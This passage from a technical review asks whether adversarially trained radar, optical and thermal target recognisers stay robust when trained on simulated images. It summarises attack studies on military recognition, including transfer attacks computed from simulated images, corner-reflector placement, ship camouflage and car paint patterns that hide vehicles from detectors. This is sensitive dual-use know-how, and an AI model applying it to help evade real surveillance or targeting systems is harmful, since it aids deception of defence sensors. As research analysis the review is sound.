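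Peng and colleagues came closest to reporting all four accuracies. They trained three networks on SAMPLE's simulated images without any defence, and all three had clean accuracy above 99.9% on those images. On measured images, clean accuracy was 66.5% for ResNet18, 58.3% for the deeper ResNet34 and 45.6% for ConvNeXt, a newer design. They also used these networks to compute attacks on measured images, but never attacked the networks themselves. The accuracies under attack, on simulated and measured images, are therefore missing for these networks.

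Such a test needs few measured images. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses just 500 measured MSTAR images, 50 per class, to test a defence against attacks. Such tests are probably missing because people who train on simulated images mostly want to raise clean accuracy on measured ones, while people who study attacks mostly train on measured images. The available evidence therefore comes from recognisers trained on measured images, some attacked with measured images and some with simulated ones.

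### Training and attack on measured images

Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, made one of the first attempts to train radar recognisers adversarially. They found that it raised accuracy by up to 10% under extended operating conditions, where test images differ markedly from the training images, for example in viewing angle or vehicle variant. When errors in the phase of the radar signal damaged the images, adversarial training sometimes saved 40% of accuracy that the recogniser would otherwise have lost. More complex networks gained more. Although the training method came from work on attacks, these results measure resistance to noise and changed conditions, not robust accuracy.

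Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) give that figure for measured images in *ARMOR*. They wanted to make recognisers small enough to run on reprogrammable chips aboard small satellites without losing their resistance to attack. They trained three networks on 2,747 measured MSTAR images against ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, then attacked them on 2,425 other measured images using twenty steps and the same budget.

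| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Conditional robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, a small network designed for radar | 97.6% | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| AlexNet, an older general-purpose network | 92.3% | 75.4% | 81.7% |
| Two-Stream, designed for radar | 94.8% | 83.8% | 88.4% |

The last column is the robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

The network with the highest clean accuracy isn't the most robust. Two-Stream's accuracy is 2.8 points lower than Attn-CNN's on clean images but 8.1 points higher on attacked ones. An engineer who trains several recognisers on simulated images and keeps the one with the best clean accuracy on measured images could easily discard the most robust one.

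Shrinking the networks had a similar effect. Wickramasinghe and colleagues removed parts of three networks that contributed little and stored the remaining weights with less precision. Clean accuracy changed by −0.7 to +0.1 points, while robust accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points. The losses in robust accuracy are small, but they occurred without any change to the images.

They also trained the same networks on measured radar images of ships, with 500 training images and 4,006 test images. Clean accuracy was only 45% to 55%, and robust accuracy was 39% to 42%. Conditional robustness was 78% to 87%, about the same as on MSTAR. This is weak evidence of resistance because some types of ship are far more common than others in the dataset, and a network that labels almost every image as the most common type is hard to fool on images of that type.

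The MSTAR figures are probably near the best that current methods achieve, since the training and test images show the same vehicles on the same ground. They may also be too high, because the evaluation used only PGD.

Recognisers trained on measured data do much worse under attack without adversarial training. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) compares its image-warping attack with PGD and other standard attacks on eight ordinary networks trained on MSTAR. White-box PGD succeeded on 73% of images on average, ranging from 60% for ConvNeXt to 82% for ResNeXt. One-step FGSM succeeded more often than PGD on three of the networks, so the PGD attack was probably weaker than it could have been, and a stronger one may succeed on more than 73% of images.

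### Attacks computed from simulated images

Peng and colleagues reversed the usual setup by training recognisers on measured images and giving the attacker only simulated ones. They argue that such an attacker knows its own vehicles and can work out the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle from intelligence and the signals it receives.

The victims were eleven undefended networks trained on the measured half of SAMPLE, ranging from AConvNet, a small design for radar, to large vision transformers. The attacker trained a ResNet18 on the simulated half, ran ten-step PGD on each simulated image with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and added the resulting perturbation to that image's measured partner. The attack success rate is the share of these altered measured images that a victim misclassifies, so robust accuracy against this attack is 100% minus that rate. The victims classified practically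 every unaltered image correctly, and random noise of the same size fooled them only about 0.1% of the time.

When the attacker trained a ResNet18 on measured images, PGD's average success rate was 51.87%. When the attacker used simulated images both to train the network and to compute the attack, the rate fell to 24.97%. Five other attack methods lost 41% to 50% of their success after the same change. Peng and colleagues then developed the transferability estimation attack (TEA), which improves the attacker's network without measured images and raised PGD's success rate to 47.36%.

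The table gives the success rate of PGD against each victim, in percent.

| Victim | Attacker's network learned from measured images | Learned from simulated images | Learned from simulated images, improved with TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 51.5 | 22.1 | 44.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 53.1 | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 55.3 | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| RegNet | 57.0 | 18.1 | 43.1 |
| EfficientNet | 60.2 | 17.3 | 54.5 |
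| DenseNet121 | 61.9 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| ResNet18 | 99.6 (white-box) | 19.9 | 35.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 28.6 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 42.0 | 44.3 | 67.6 |
| Vision Transformer | 60.5 | 32.9 | 62.0 |
| VGG16 | 48.7 | 21.5 | 49.1 |
| Average | 51.9 | 25.0 | 47.4 |

The average in the first column leaves out the white-box case, ResNet18. Leaving ResNet18 out of the other two averages as well changes them only slightly, to 25.5% and 48.5%.

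The improved attack almost matches the attack from measured images on average, but largely because it does unusually well against two networks. It succeeds on 66% of images against the Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, compared with 35% for the attack from measured images. It succeeds on 40% against the first six networks in the table, compared with 56%. An attacker with only simulated images is therefore a serious threat to some recognisers and a much weaker one to others. A defender can't tell from clean accuracy which kind they have, since all eleven victim networks scored at least 99.78% on clean images.

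The comparison also sets an improved attack from simulated images against a plain attack from measured ones. PGD transfers poorly, and better transfer attacks leave a wider gap between simulated and measured images. One such attack is designed to find perturbations that still work if the image shifts by a few pixels. It succeeded on 78.7% of images when the attacker had measured images and 42.5% when the attacker had simulated ones. TEA raised the success rate from simulated images to 56.2%, which is still 22 points lower. So Peng and colleagues showed that the simulation gap protects a recogniser less than the plain attacks suggest, but still gives some protection.

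### Testing on the training images

The victim models had nearly perfect accuracy because Peng and colleagues trained them on all 1,345 measured images and then attacked the same images, as SAMPLE is so small. This causes two errors that work in different directions.

Networks usually have wider margins on images they trained on than on new ones. A fielded recogniser classifies only new images, so the attacks might succeed more often against it than they did here. The success rate would also include the mistakes the recogniser would make without any attack.

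The attacker with measured images had an unrealistic advantage, because its network was trained on the same 1,345 images as the victims. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same incidental patterns, so an attack designed on one can exploit those patterns in another. Part of the drop in success rate from 51.87% to 24.97% may therefore come from losing the victims' training images rather than from the difference between simulated and measured images. An attacker with other measured images of the same vehicles would probably have a success rate between the two.

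Peng and colleagues give some evidence that this matters. When they trained the attacker's network and the victims on separate random selections of 70% of the images, the attacks transferred less well, though TEA still helped. Adding speckle to the simulated training images or blurring them made little difference. They suggest that the vehicle's electromagnetic structure matters most in a simulated image, so an attacker could manage with a cruder simulation than SAMPLE's. This may be true, but speckle and blur are mild faults, and they didn't test errors that change the structure itself, such as a turret pointing the wrong way or a missing bumper.

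Peng and colleagues also tried universal perturbations, where the attacker computes a single pattern and adds it to every image. Two such patterns, computed from the simulated network, fooled the victims on 28.2% and 25.7% of images. PGD, which computes a separate perturbation for each pair of simulated and measured images, fooled them on 25.0%. An attacker with a plain simulated network thus gained nothing from knowing the exact view of the vehicle. However, SAMPLE's vehicles are all centred and all face within the same 70° of azimuth, so a fixed pattern works more easily there than it would against vehicles seen from every side.

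### What makes an attack cross the gap

The attacker can't compute the victim's gradient on a measured image, so TEA estimates how closely the attacker's own gradient matches it. The first part of the estimate measures how similar the gradients of the attacker's network are for a simulated image and a noisy copy, which stands in for the unknown measured image. The second part measures how close the gradients stay to those of the network before adjustment, which already shares some attack directions with networks trained on measured images. The attacker adjusts the network's weights, and then some details of its design, to raise the estimate.

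To test the estimate, Peng and colleagues made 100 random variants of the simulated ResNet18 and compared each variant's estimate with its actual success on measured images. The correlation was 0.85, and it rose to 0.94 when they started from a network with adjusted weights. Because the estimate is based on noisy copies of simulated images, these high correlations suggest that a network whose gradients are steady around simulated images has learned features that measured images share.

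One of the methods compared with TEA trains the attacker's network on adversarial examples with very small perturbations, a mild form of adversarial training. When the attacker's networks were trained on simulated images, this raised the attack's success rate from 25.0% to 30.5% for ResNet18, from 17.6% to 29.4% for ResNet34, and from 39.0% to 44.6% for ConvNeXt. Mild adversarial training on simulated images therefore moved the networks' sensitive directions closer to those of networks trained on measured images.

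Training ResNet18 on simulated images with added Gaussian noise raised its clean accuracy on measured images from 66.5% to 90.9%, but attacks computed with it succeeded less often, on 17.6% of images instead of 25.0%. Dropout also raised clean accuracy, to 81.1%, and lowered the attack success rate to 20.9%. The full TEA method cut clean accuracy to 46.8% but raised the attack success rate to 45.2%.

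In these results, adversarial training on simulated images changes the network's gradients differently from training with noise, and a small adversarial budget brings them nearer to those of a network trained on measured images. This fits the idea that adversarial training favours features that simulated and measured images share. The evidence is indirect, though. Smoother networks often produce attacks that transfer better even where there is no simulation gap, and a network that is good for computing attacks isn't necessarily good at resisting them. Peng and colleagues didn't attack these mildly hardened networks, so the networks' robust accuracy on measured images is unknown.

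### Follow-up work in Xi'an

*Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025), from a group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, studies the same threat ("S2M" stands for synthetic-to-measured). Despite its title, the paper proposes a stronger attack and no defence. Like TEA, FUA works in stages, but it has three instead of two. It adjusts the weights of a network trained on simulated images, trains the network further on an artificial dataset designed to smooth its decision boundaries, then changes its internal design. The group finds that FUA transfers to measured images better than earlier methods across various attacks.

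A stronger attack can help defenders find weak recognisers, which is presumably what "resistance" in the title refers to. The attack doesn't make any recogniser more resistant, but a reader searching for defences against attacks from simulated images could easily mistake it for a defence.

*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* describes a defence developed by researchers at the same university. A network rebuilds each incoming image before the recogniser classifies it, trying to keep only the information that helps tell the classes apart. The strongest echoes from the vehicle guide the rebuilding, because their arrangement changes less under attack than the image's appearance does.

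Relying on the arrangement of bright points is a sensible defence for measured images, where the strong echoes are real. It would be riskier for a recogniser trained on simulated images, because simulators often get the strong echoes wrong, which is why Camus and colleagues deleted some of them at random during training. The defence might therefore work well against attacks but badly across the simulation gap. Testing this would require training the defence on simulated images and evaluating it on measured ones.

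### Physical attacks that exist only in simulation

All the attacks described so far change the pixels of a finished image. A real opponent rarely has access to the image but can change the scene being imaged. The usual proposal is to add bright points to a vehicle's image by placing corner reflectors on or near the vehicle. These are simple metal shapes that send radar waves straight back to the radar.

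Peng and colleagues tried a version of this using only information from simulated images. For 100 SAMPLE images, ten per class, they used the ResNet18 trained on simulated images to choose three extra bright points, then added these digitally to the measured images. The attack fooled four victim models on an average of 26% of images, and on 35% after TEA. With only 100 images, the rate for each victim is uncertain by four or five percentage points, but TEA raised it for all four.

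This attack also shows the limits of a pixel budget. Three bright points leave most of the image unchanged but alter a few pixels by far more than 8 or 16 grey levels. A recogniser trained to withstand small changes to every pixel has no guarantee against these larger changes, even if its robustness carries over fully to measured images.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, made the simulation more realistic. They looked for an arrangement of reflectors that works over a range of viewing angles, whereas earlier work assumed that the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be and could point each reflector straight at it. They computed how strongly each reflector reflects the radar signal from each direction, and passed its echo through the same steps that turn a radar's raw signal into an image. In a white-box attack with four reflectors, the arrangement fooled AConvNet on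 69.1% of images.

Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has validated a corner-reflector attack from end to end with a flight, and that every evaluation in the field relies on simulation. Attackers therefore face a simulation gap too. It may be narrower than the defender's, because a corner reflector has a few flat plates and a known shape, so its echo is much easier to compute than a tank's. But the reflector's echo also interferes with the echoes of the vehicle and the ground, and someone has to put the reflector in the right place. Success rates from simulation probably overstate how often these attacks would work against a real radar, by an unknown amount.

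The same question arises for ships photographed with ordinary cameras. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied patterns that make a network mistake a frigate for a civilian ship. The images are measured data, taken from a ship-spotting website, and only the attack is simulated. The researchers marked an area on each of 500 frigate photographs and trained a network to fill it with a pattern. They blurred its edges slightly and made the pattern 90% opaque so that it would look like paint.

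The recognisers had learned from up to 93,000 photographs of military and civilian ships. Before the attack, the team checked whether any odd-looking patch would easily confuse them. They covered the area the attack would cover with pieces of cruise ship or a checkerboard, and the recognisers still identified the frigates as military. The network produced striped patterns, and the one trained against a particular recogniser fooled it easily. To find a pattern that would work on unknown recognisers, the team then trained against four at once, aiming to lower their confidence that the ship was military to below 25%. They concluded that this weakens a wider range of recognisers than training against one.

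The controls are good, but Løkken and colleagues tested each pattern on only six frigate photographs and didn't paint a ship. Their earlier work suggests the patterns would be somewhat less effective at sea. In that work, the patterns held up fairly well against added noise and clutter, but weakened more when the team reduced the contrast or resolution, as haze, distance and a poorer camera all do.

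No study in this group tested whether an attack that succeeded in simulation also succeeded in a new measurement. So it is still unknown whether physical attacks carry over to measured data, and these studies can't be used to judge the robustness of a recogniser trained in simulation.

### What the missing number might be

In experiments by Peng and colleagues, attacks built from simulated images fooled a ResNet18 recogniser 20% of the time, and improved versions fooled it 36% of the time. A white-box attack on measured images fooled it 99.6% of the time, so the lower rates don't show that measured images are fairly safe from attack. Withstanding an attacker with poor information is useful, but it is very weak evidence of the robust accuracy that adversarial training aims for.

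The success rates may also not apply to recognisers trained on simulated images. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the attacker's network had learned from simulated images and the defender's from measured ones. If the defender also trains on simulated images, both networks have learned from the same kind of data, and perhaps from the same vehicle models, because Camus and colleagues took theirs from the internet. Success rates doubled when the attacker's network had learned from the defender's own images, which suggests that an attacker with a simulator could succeed more than 25% of the time against a recogniser trained in simulation. The perturbation would still have to carry over from a simulated image to a measured one, and adversarial training might stop it, because the recogniser would have trained on very similar perturbations. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

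The results on measured MSTAR images allow a rough guess at the missing robust accuracy. In the margin model, an attack lowers a recogniser's accuracy by a fixed amount on the probit scale. For the three networks in *ARMOR*, that drop is 1.28 for Attn-CNN, 0.74 for AlexNet and 0.64 for Two-Stream. Suppose a recogniser trained on simulated images has a clean accuracy of 87% on measured MSTAR, as in the 2026 study by Camus and colleagues. If an attack lowered its accuracy by one of these amounts, its robust accuracy would be about 44%, 65% or 69%, compared with 76%, 75% and 84% for the networks trained on measured images.

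The guess has a wide range because it depends heavily on the network. It is also probably too high, because a recogniser trained on simulated images may be more sensitive to perturbations of measured ones. Its robust accuracy could be far below 44%.

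## What do experiments on optical and infrared images show?

As with radar, no published study appears to have trained a vehicle or aircraft recogniser on simulated optical or infrared images and then attacked it on measured ones. But photographs are much cheaper to collect than radar images, so optical researchers have been able to test parts of the question that radar researchers haven't.

### Where the simulated images go wrong

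Most errors in rendered images come from how they model the lighting, the surfaces and the camera. SPEED+ is a public dataset of about 60,000 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and about 9,500 photographs of a physical mock-up. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) reports that the SPEED+ renderer shades sunlit foil and metal with a formula chosen for speed. Real foil and machined metal reflect more like mirrors, and a strong lamp produces sharp highlights and hard shadows. It also saturates the camera, so the brightest pixels all record the same maximum value. In the photographs taken under a lamp that imitates the sun, 2.8% of pixels were saturated, compared with 0.07% in the rendered images.

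Rendered objects also tend to look too clean and sharp. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) placed rendered cars on overhead images and blurred them by different amounts to imitate aerial photographs. Detectors trained with very little or very much blur were less accurate on real, unattacked photographs, which is what the team means by calling them "less robust".

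A thermal infrared image depends on things that a photograph doesn't show. Roughly, the radiation that reaches the camera from a surface at temperature *T* is

$$L = \tau\,\big[\,e\,B(T) + (1-e)\,B(T_{\text{env}})\,\big] + (1-\tau)\,B(T_{\text{air}})$$

Here *B*(*T*) is the radiation a perfect emitter would give off at temperature *T*, and *e* is the emissivity, the fraction of that radiation the real surface gives off. The surface reflects radiation from its surroundings in proportion to 1 − *e*. The air lets a fraction τ through and adds radiation of its own.

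The simulator can get the surface temperature, the material or the atmosphere wrong. Thermal cameras use wavelengths around 4 μm and 10 μm, and a surface at 32°C instead of 27°C emits about 22% more radiation at 4 μm and about 8% more at 10 μm. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity than painted steel and mostly reflects the cold sky, so simulating a warm painted panel as bare metal can make it look cold. If the simulated air lets 90% of the radiation through and the real air lets through only 70%, the contrast between vehicle and ground is 22% lower than in the simulation.

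Thermal cameras make robust accuracies harder to compare because many of them scale the grey levels to fit the range of temperatures in view. If 256 levels cover 30 degrees, a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change a pixel by about one degree. If a hot exhaust stretches the range to 100 degrees, the same budget allows a change of about three degrees.

### Traffic signs learned from drawings

In the optical experiment closest to the missing test, Jin and Rinard (2021, *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*) trained a recogniser on 43 drawings of traffic signs, one for each class in a German collection of photographs. A program varied each drawing's pose and placed it on an unrealistic background, often the previous training image, which showed a sign from a different class. If the network had begun to associate some detail of that image with the earlier class, it then had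 to unlearn the association.

The method also includes adversarial training with PGD under an L∞ budget, with separate values of ε for the sign and the background. Its purpose was to close the simulation gap. Jin and Rinard assume that every real image lies within ε of some image that their program could produce, so a network that is right everywhere within that distance should be right on real images too. The assumption is generous, since a shadow across a sign changes its pixels by far more than most training budgets allow, but the training helped a lot. These are clean accuracies on 12,630 photographs:

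| Training | Clean accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Drawings on random backgrounds | 72.1% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 86.4% |
| Drawings on earlier training images | 87.3% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 95.9% |
| Photographs, same network design | 98% |

Adversarial training added 14.3 points with random backgrounds and 8.6 points with the other method. An earlier group had trained on 100,000 rendered signs with realistic backgrounds and reached 79.2%. The benefit of adversarial training depended on the task. In the paper with the 14.3-point gain, it added only 1.4 points on handwritten digits but 21 points on handwritten characters from many alphabets.

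Jin and Rinard then attacked the networks on drawings rather than photographs. The PGD attacker could change only the background pixels, not the sign. The budget ranged from 0 to 255/255, and the maximum let the attacker replace the background completely. The attack started from random noise in half of the tests and from the previous image in the other half. Starting from the previous image usually made the attack stronger.

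The paper plots accuracy against ε, on an axis marked at 0, 4, 16, 64 and 255 (out of 255), and describes the curves in words. The network trained on photographs did worse on the drawings even at ε = 0. Its accuracy fell very quickly as ε grew and eventually reached zero. When the attack started from the previous image, only the network trained on drawings with the full method kept "passable accuracy" at the largest ε.

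This is good evidence that a network can learn from simulated images to ignore a background, even an adversarial one, and that 98% clean accuracy on photographs doesn't guarantee this ability. But the test favoured the network trained on drawings, which faced familiar images and an attack much like the one in its training. The other network faced unfamiliar images, and Jin and Rinard don't mention any adversarial training for it. So the results don't separate the effect of the training images from that of the training method. Artificial images alone don't seem to make networks resistant, since *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that networks trained on them were usually more vulnerable than networks trained on real images.

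The result also covers only changes to the background. Resistance to these is valuable because military recognisers can rely too much on the ground around a vehicle, as Shaya showed for MSTAR. But an attacker who paints the vehicle changes exactly the pixels that Jin and Rinard held fixed. They could have measured accuracy under attack on photographs just by running PGD on the ones they had already used to measure clean accuracy.

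*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reports robust accuracy after adversarial training on synthesised signs. The researchers redesigned the signs to make recognisers harder to fool. A network trained on the new designs had a robust accuracy of 69.26%, compared with 52.67% for one trained on the standard designs. The researchers compared their synthesised signs with the German photographs to judge how realistic they were. But existing photographs can't show the new designs, so the gain of almost 17 points is probably weak evidence about real images.

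### Lighting chosen by an adversary

An attacker doesn't have to work on pixels. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a renderer that calculates how every pixel changes when the lighting or the shape of an object changes. If *U* describes the lighting, *I* is the image and *C* is the attacker's cost, which is low when the network is wrong, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial U} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U}$$

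The first factor on the right is the usual gradient with respect to the image, and the second comes from the renderer. Gradient descent using their product finds lighting that fools the network. The renderer represents the lighting with a few smooth functions, so the image looks natural even when many pixels have changed a lot.

The team added 100 renderings to the training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested the networks on 500 real photographs. Clean accuracy was 4.6% without the renderings, 40.4% when their lighting was random and 65.8% when it was adversarial. With the same number of images, adversarial lighting therefore gave 25 points higher accuracy than random lighting.

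The 2022 radar ablation by Camus and colleagues had no such random control. The lighting experiment was small, though, and the 65.8% measures accuracy on ordinary photographs, not resistance to attacks on them.

The renderer also assumes that surfaces are matt and that light bounces only once before reaching the camera. An adversary limited to this renderer can't produce the mirror-like highlights that SPEED+ lacks, so it can't prepare a network for them.

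### Which gains carry over to photographs

Dolgov asked how much of an improvement on rendered images carries over to photographs. His network estimates a satellite's distance and orientation instead of its class, so the results are given as orientation error, the angle between the estimated and true orientations. Random guessing gives an average error of 126°. He tested the network on two sets of photographs, 6,740 taken in diffuse light like that reflected from the Earth and 2,791 taken under the harsh lamp. He did not use any photographs of the mock-up for training or for choosing settings.

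All the networks started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs. In the simplest version, Dolgov kept the ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a small set of layers on top of it. The table gives the average error over three training runs, converted from radians.

| Training on rendered images | Rendered images | Photographs, diffuse light | Photographs, harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|
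| Top layers only, 4,000 images | 95° | 112° | 117° |
| Top layers only, 28,000 images and richer features | 59° | 101° | 114° |
| Last stage of the ResNet as well | 18° | 67° | 88° |
| The same, with random changes to brightness, blur and glare | 18° | 57° | 84° |

More images and richer features cut the error on rendered images by 36°. About a third of that gain carried over to photographs in diffuse light, but only 3° (9%) carried over to photographs under the harsh lamp. Training the last stage of the ResNet cut the error on rendered images by another 41°, of which 83% carried over in diffuse light and 63% under the lamp.

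The size of a gain on rendered images didn't predict how much of it carried over. Letting the network change its internal features helped far more than giving fixed features more data. Even the better network kept only 55% of its advantage over guessing in diffuse light and 36% under the lamp.

Dolgov added the random changes in the last row to prepare the network for harsh sunlight. They lowered the error in diffuse light by about 10° in all three runs. Under the harsh lamp they helped in two runs and hurt in one, and the differences were no larger than those between runs. He attributes this to the soft, smooth glare he added, which looks more like diffuse light than like the highlights and hard shadows of a lamp. So domain randomisation over a wide range of settings doesn't help if the real conditions lie outside that range.

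Dolgov also tested whether the network's uncertainty could be estimated reliably. For each version, he found a range of orientations around the estimate that contained the true one in 90% of held-out rendered images. For the networks with the last stage trained, that range contained the true orientation in 21% to 38% of the photographs in diffuse light and 9% to 15% of those under the lamp. The 90% guarantee applies to images from the same source as those used to set the range.

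None of the main experiments includes an adversarial attack, so the 63% and 83% are shares of a gain in clean performance. "Directional Robustness" in the paper's subtitle refers to accuracy under different kinds of lighting. Adversarial training also changes a network's internal features, so its benefits might carry over as much as those of training the last stage did, but Dolgov didn't test this.

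In a 2019 competition on SPEED, the predecessor of SPEED+, scores on rendered images also predicted scores on photographs poorly. The top ten entries had error scores between 2.7 and 40 times as high on photographs of the mock-up as on rendered images. The winner, chosen on rendered images, had the largest increase, and the runner-up did best on the photographs. Dolgov warns that such ratios make weak networks look better than they are, because a network that is bad on rendered images has less room to get worse.

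### Vehicles seen from above

The overhead study by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues is closer to military recognition, and one of its authors works at the US Army's research laboratory. Its networks detect small vehicles in aerial images but don't identify their type. The team trained three designs on 30,000 rendered images and also on about 120,000 real aerial photographs from New Zealand. The table shows results on images that were not attacked, measured by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding vehicles and penalises false alarms.

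| Detector | Trained on photographs, tested on photographs | Trained on rendered images, tested on photographs | Trained on rendered images, tested on rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 93.50 | 49.09 | 99.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.34 | 59.21 | 99.49 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.21 | 63.54 | 99.95 |

The detectors trained on rendered images were nearly perfect on similar images but scored 36 to 51 points lower on photographs. Those trained on photographs scored 93 to 96 on the rendered images, so the large drop occurred only from rendered images to photographs. Part of that drop comes from the backgrounds rather than the rendered cars, because the backgrounds in the rendered training images came from Google Maps, whereas the test photographs came from the same aerial survey as the training photographs.

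The attack was a paint pattern, optimised to make all three detectors miss any car painted with it. The team calculated the pattern with a fast renderer that supplies gradients, then applied it to cars in Blender, which simulates light more realistically but supplies no gradients. The success rate is the number of cars that a detector found without the pattern but missed with it, minus the number it found only with the pattern, divided by the number it found without the pattern. The next table gives this rate, averaged over the detectors trained on rendered images.

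| Change to the car | Fast renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, whole car | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Any pattern, windows left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks of about 15 cm in five fixed colours, windows left clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Altered body shape, original paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |

The strongest pattern lost about a quarter of its success from the fast renderer to Blender. The pattern of large blocks in five colours, which would be the easiest to apply to a real car, became more than three times as successful. Random blocks also hid far more cars in Blender, which suggests that the detectors recognised the Blender cars less securely to begin with. A success rate from one simulator can therefore be too high or too low, and the ranking of the attacks can change. In the fast renderer, the pattern with clear windows and freely chosen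 colours was far more successful than the blocks in five colours, but the two were equal in Blender.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues attacked detectors only on simulated images, and they didn't adversarially train any of them. The rates therefore show how well undefended detectors perform under attack on two kinds of simulated image. They also suggest that the gap between simulators takes little effort to measure before anyone paints a real vehicle.

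### Attacks taken out of the computer

Perturbations designed for one fixed image often fail once someone prints and photographs them, because the viewpoint, the lighting and the camera's noise all change. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a way round this, which is to design the perturbation for many such changes at once. In the notation used earlier, the attacker solves

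$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

where *t* is a random change of view, noise or distortion, drawn from a range 𝒯 that the attacker chooses. This is domain randomisation in the service of the attacker. The researchers used it to make printed images and physical objects that kept fooling networks from different viewpoints. "Robust" in the title describes the attack, and not a network that resists it.

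The method suggests that an attack designed in simulation can work on a real camera if 𝒯 covers what the camera will record. Dolgov's results on harsh light apply to attackers too. If the simulator never produces mirror-like highlights, the attacker can't design a pattern that still works when they appear.

In at least one case, simulation slightly understated how well an attack works in reality. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) studies attacks that shine near-infrared light, just beyond visible red, onto traffic signs. The researchers photographed signs with and without a real infrared lamp, and also added the light to images digitally. The attack succeeded on 100% of the real images and 88% to 94% of the simulated ones. The attacker queries the recogniser repeatedly while searching, about 22 times per attack in the best setting with the real images.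 The attacker therefore seems to have searched separately on each kind of image, which is easier than designing an attack in simulation that must work on the first try in the field.

### Thermal images

Near-infrared cameras mostly record reflected light, as ordinary cameras do, so that result doesn't help much with thermal imagers, where temperature matters most. Open studies that train a thermal recogniser on simulated images and test it on measured ones are hard to find, even studies that measure only clean accuracy. Some may exist in restricted reports, because much of this work is military.

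*A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes a US Army database of 600,000 measured visible and infrared (3 to 5 μm) images for target recognition. The images show people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles at different distances and angles. The database also contains weather records and the temperature differences of the targets. Only researchers in NATO countries can use it.

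With those records, researchers could build an infrared counterpart to SAMPLE. A simulator could use temperatures and weather from the database instead of assumed values, which would leave the vehicle's shape, the emissivities and the sensor as the main sources of error. The images have 16 bits per pixel, so researchers could convert measured and simulated images to one fixed temperature scale before attacking them and express the perturbation budget in degrees.

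The overhead study is still the best available guide to the clean loss, but thermal recognisers could do better or worse than its detectors. A thermal simulator doesn't have to reproduce paint colours or sunlit highlights, but the same tank can look quite different in a thermal image an hour after its engine stops.

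## Does adversarial robustness survive other changes between training and test images?

Researchers working with ordinary photographs have run the test that is missing for radar. They trained networks against attacks on one kind of image, then attacked them on another. None of these experiments reproduces a simulation gap, because the networks learned from real images rather than simulated ones. But the changes studied include new backgrounds and cameras, noise, and drawing styles, and the larger studies give clean and robust accuracy before and after the change.

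### From a ranking to a comparison of losses

*RobustBench* (2020) tested its CIFAR-10 networks on three other test sets: the original test photographs with noise, blur and similar damage added; CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set by Recht and colleagues; and CINIC-10, which has photographs from a different source. It attacked each network on these images using AutoAttack and the attack budget from training. Networks with higher robust accuracy on the original test set also had higher robust accuracy on the other three.

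That result concerns the networks' ranking, which could stay the same even if every network lost half its robustness. Li and colleagues add on the OODRobustBench project page that the result is based on only 39 networks of two closely related designs.

Li and colleagues compared the losses in clean and robust accuracy across 706 networks. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks on four new sets of pictures, one of which contains drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, and on 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths each. They tested the ImageNet networks on a similar mix. They attacked each network on the changed images with the same norm and budget as in training. Their attack was faster than AutoAttack, and its results on the standard images differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.16 points on average.

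On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points under an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 points under an L2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, it fell by an average of 27 points under an L∞ budget of 4/255. For the network with the highest robust accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%, a relative loss of 18%, and robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, a relative loss of 37%.

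The loss of robust accuracy depended heavily on the type of change. On CIFAR-10, it was 38 points on the artistic pictures, 30 in fog and 32 when the contrast changed. Fog also lowers contrast, which makes an attack with a fixed ε stronger, so some of these losses may come from the scale of the pixel values.

Gaussian noise usually did less damage, lowering robust accuracy by 9 points on average. But with one training method, HAT, the drop was 46 points, and HAT's results on the standard photographs showed no sign of this weakness. The ground in simulated radar images often has the wrong speckle, so a recogniser with a similar weakness could look robust on simulated images and fail on measured ones.

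### What predicts robustness after the change

For most changes, a linear fit from networks' robust accuracy on the standard images explained more than 90% of the variation in their robust accuracy on the changed ones. Clean accuracy on the standard photographs was a poor predictor, and on CIFAR-10 it had no evident correlation with robust accuracy after the change. A radar recogniser's clean accuracy on simulated images may therefore be a poor guide to its robust accuracy on measured ones.

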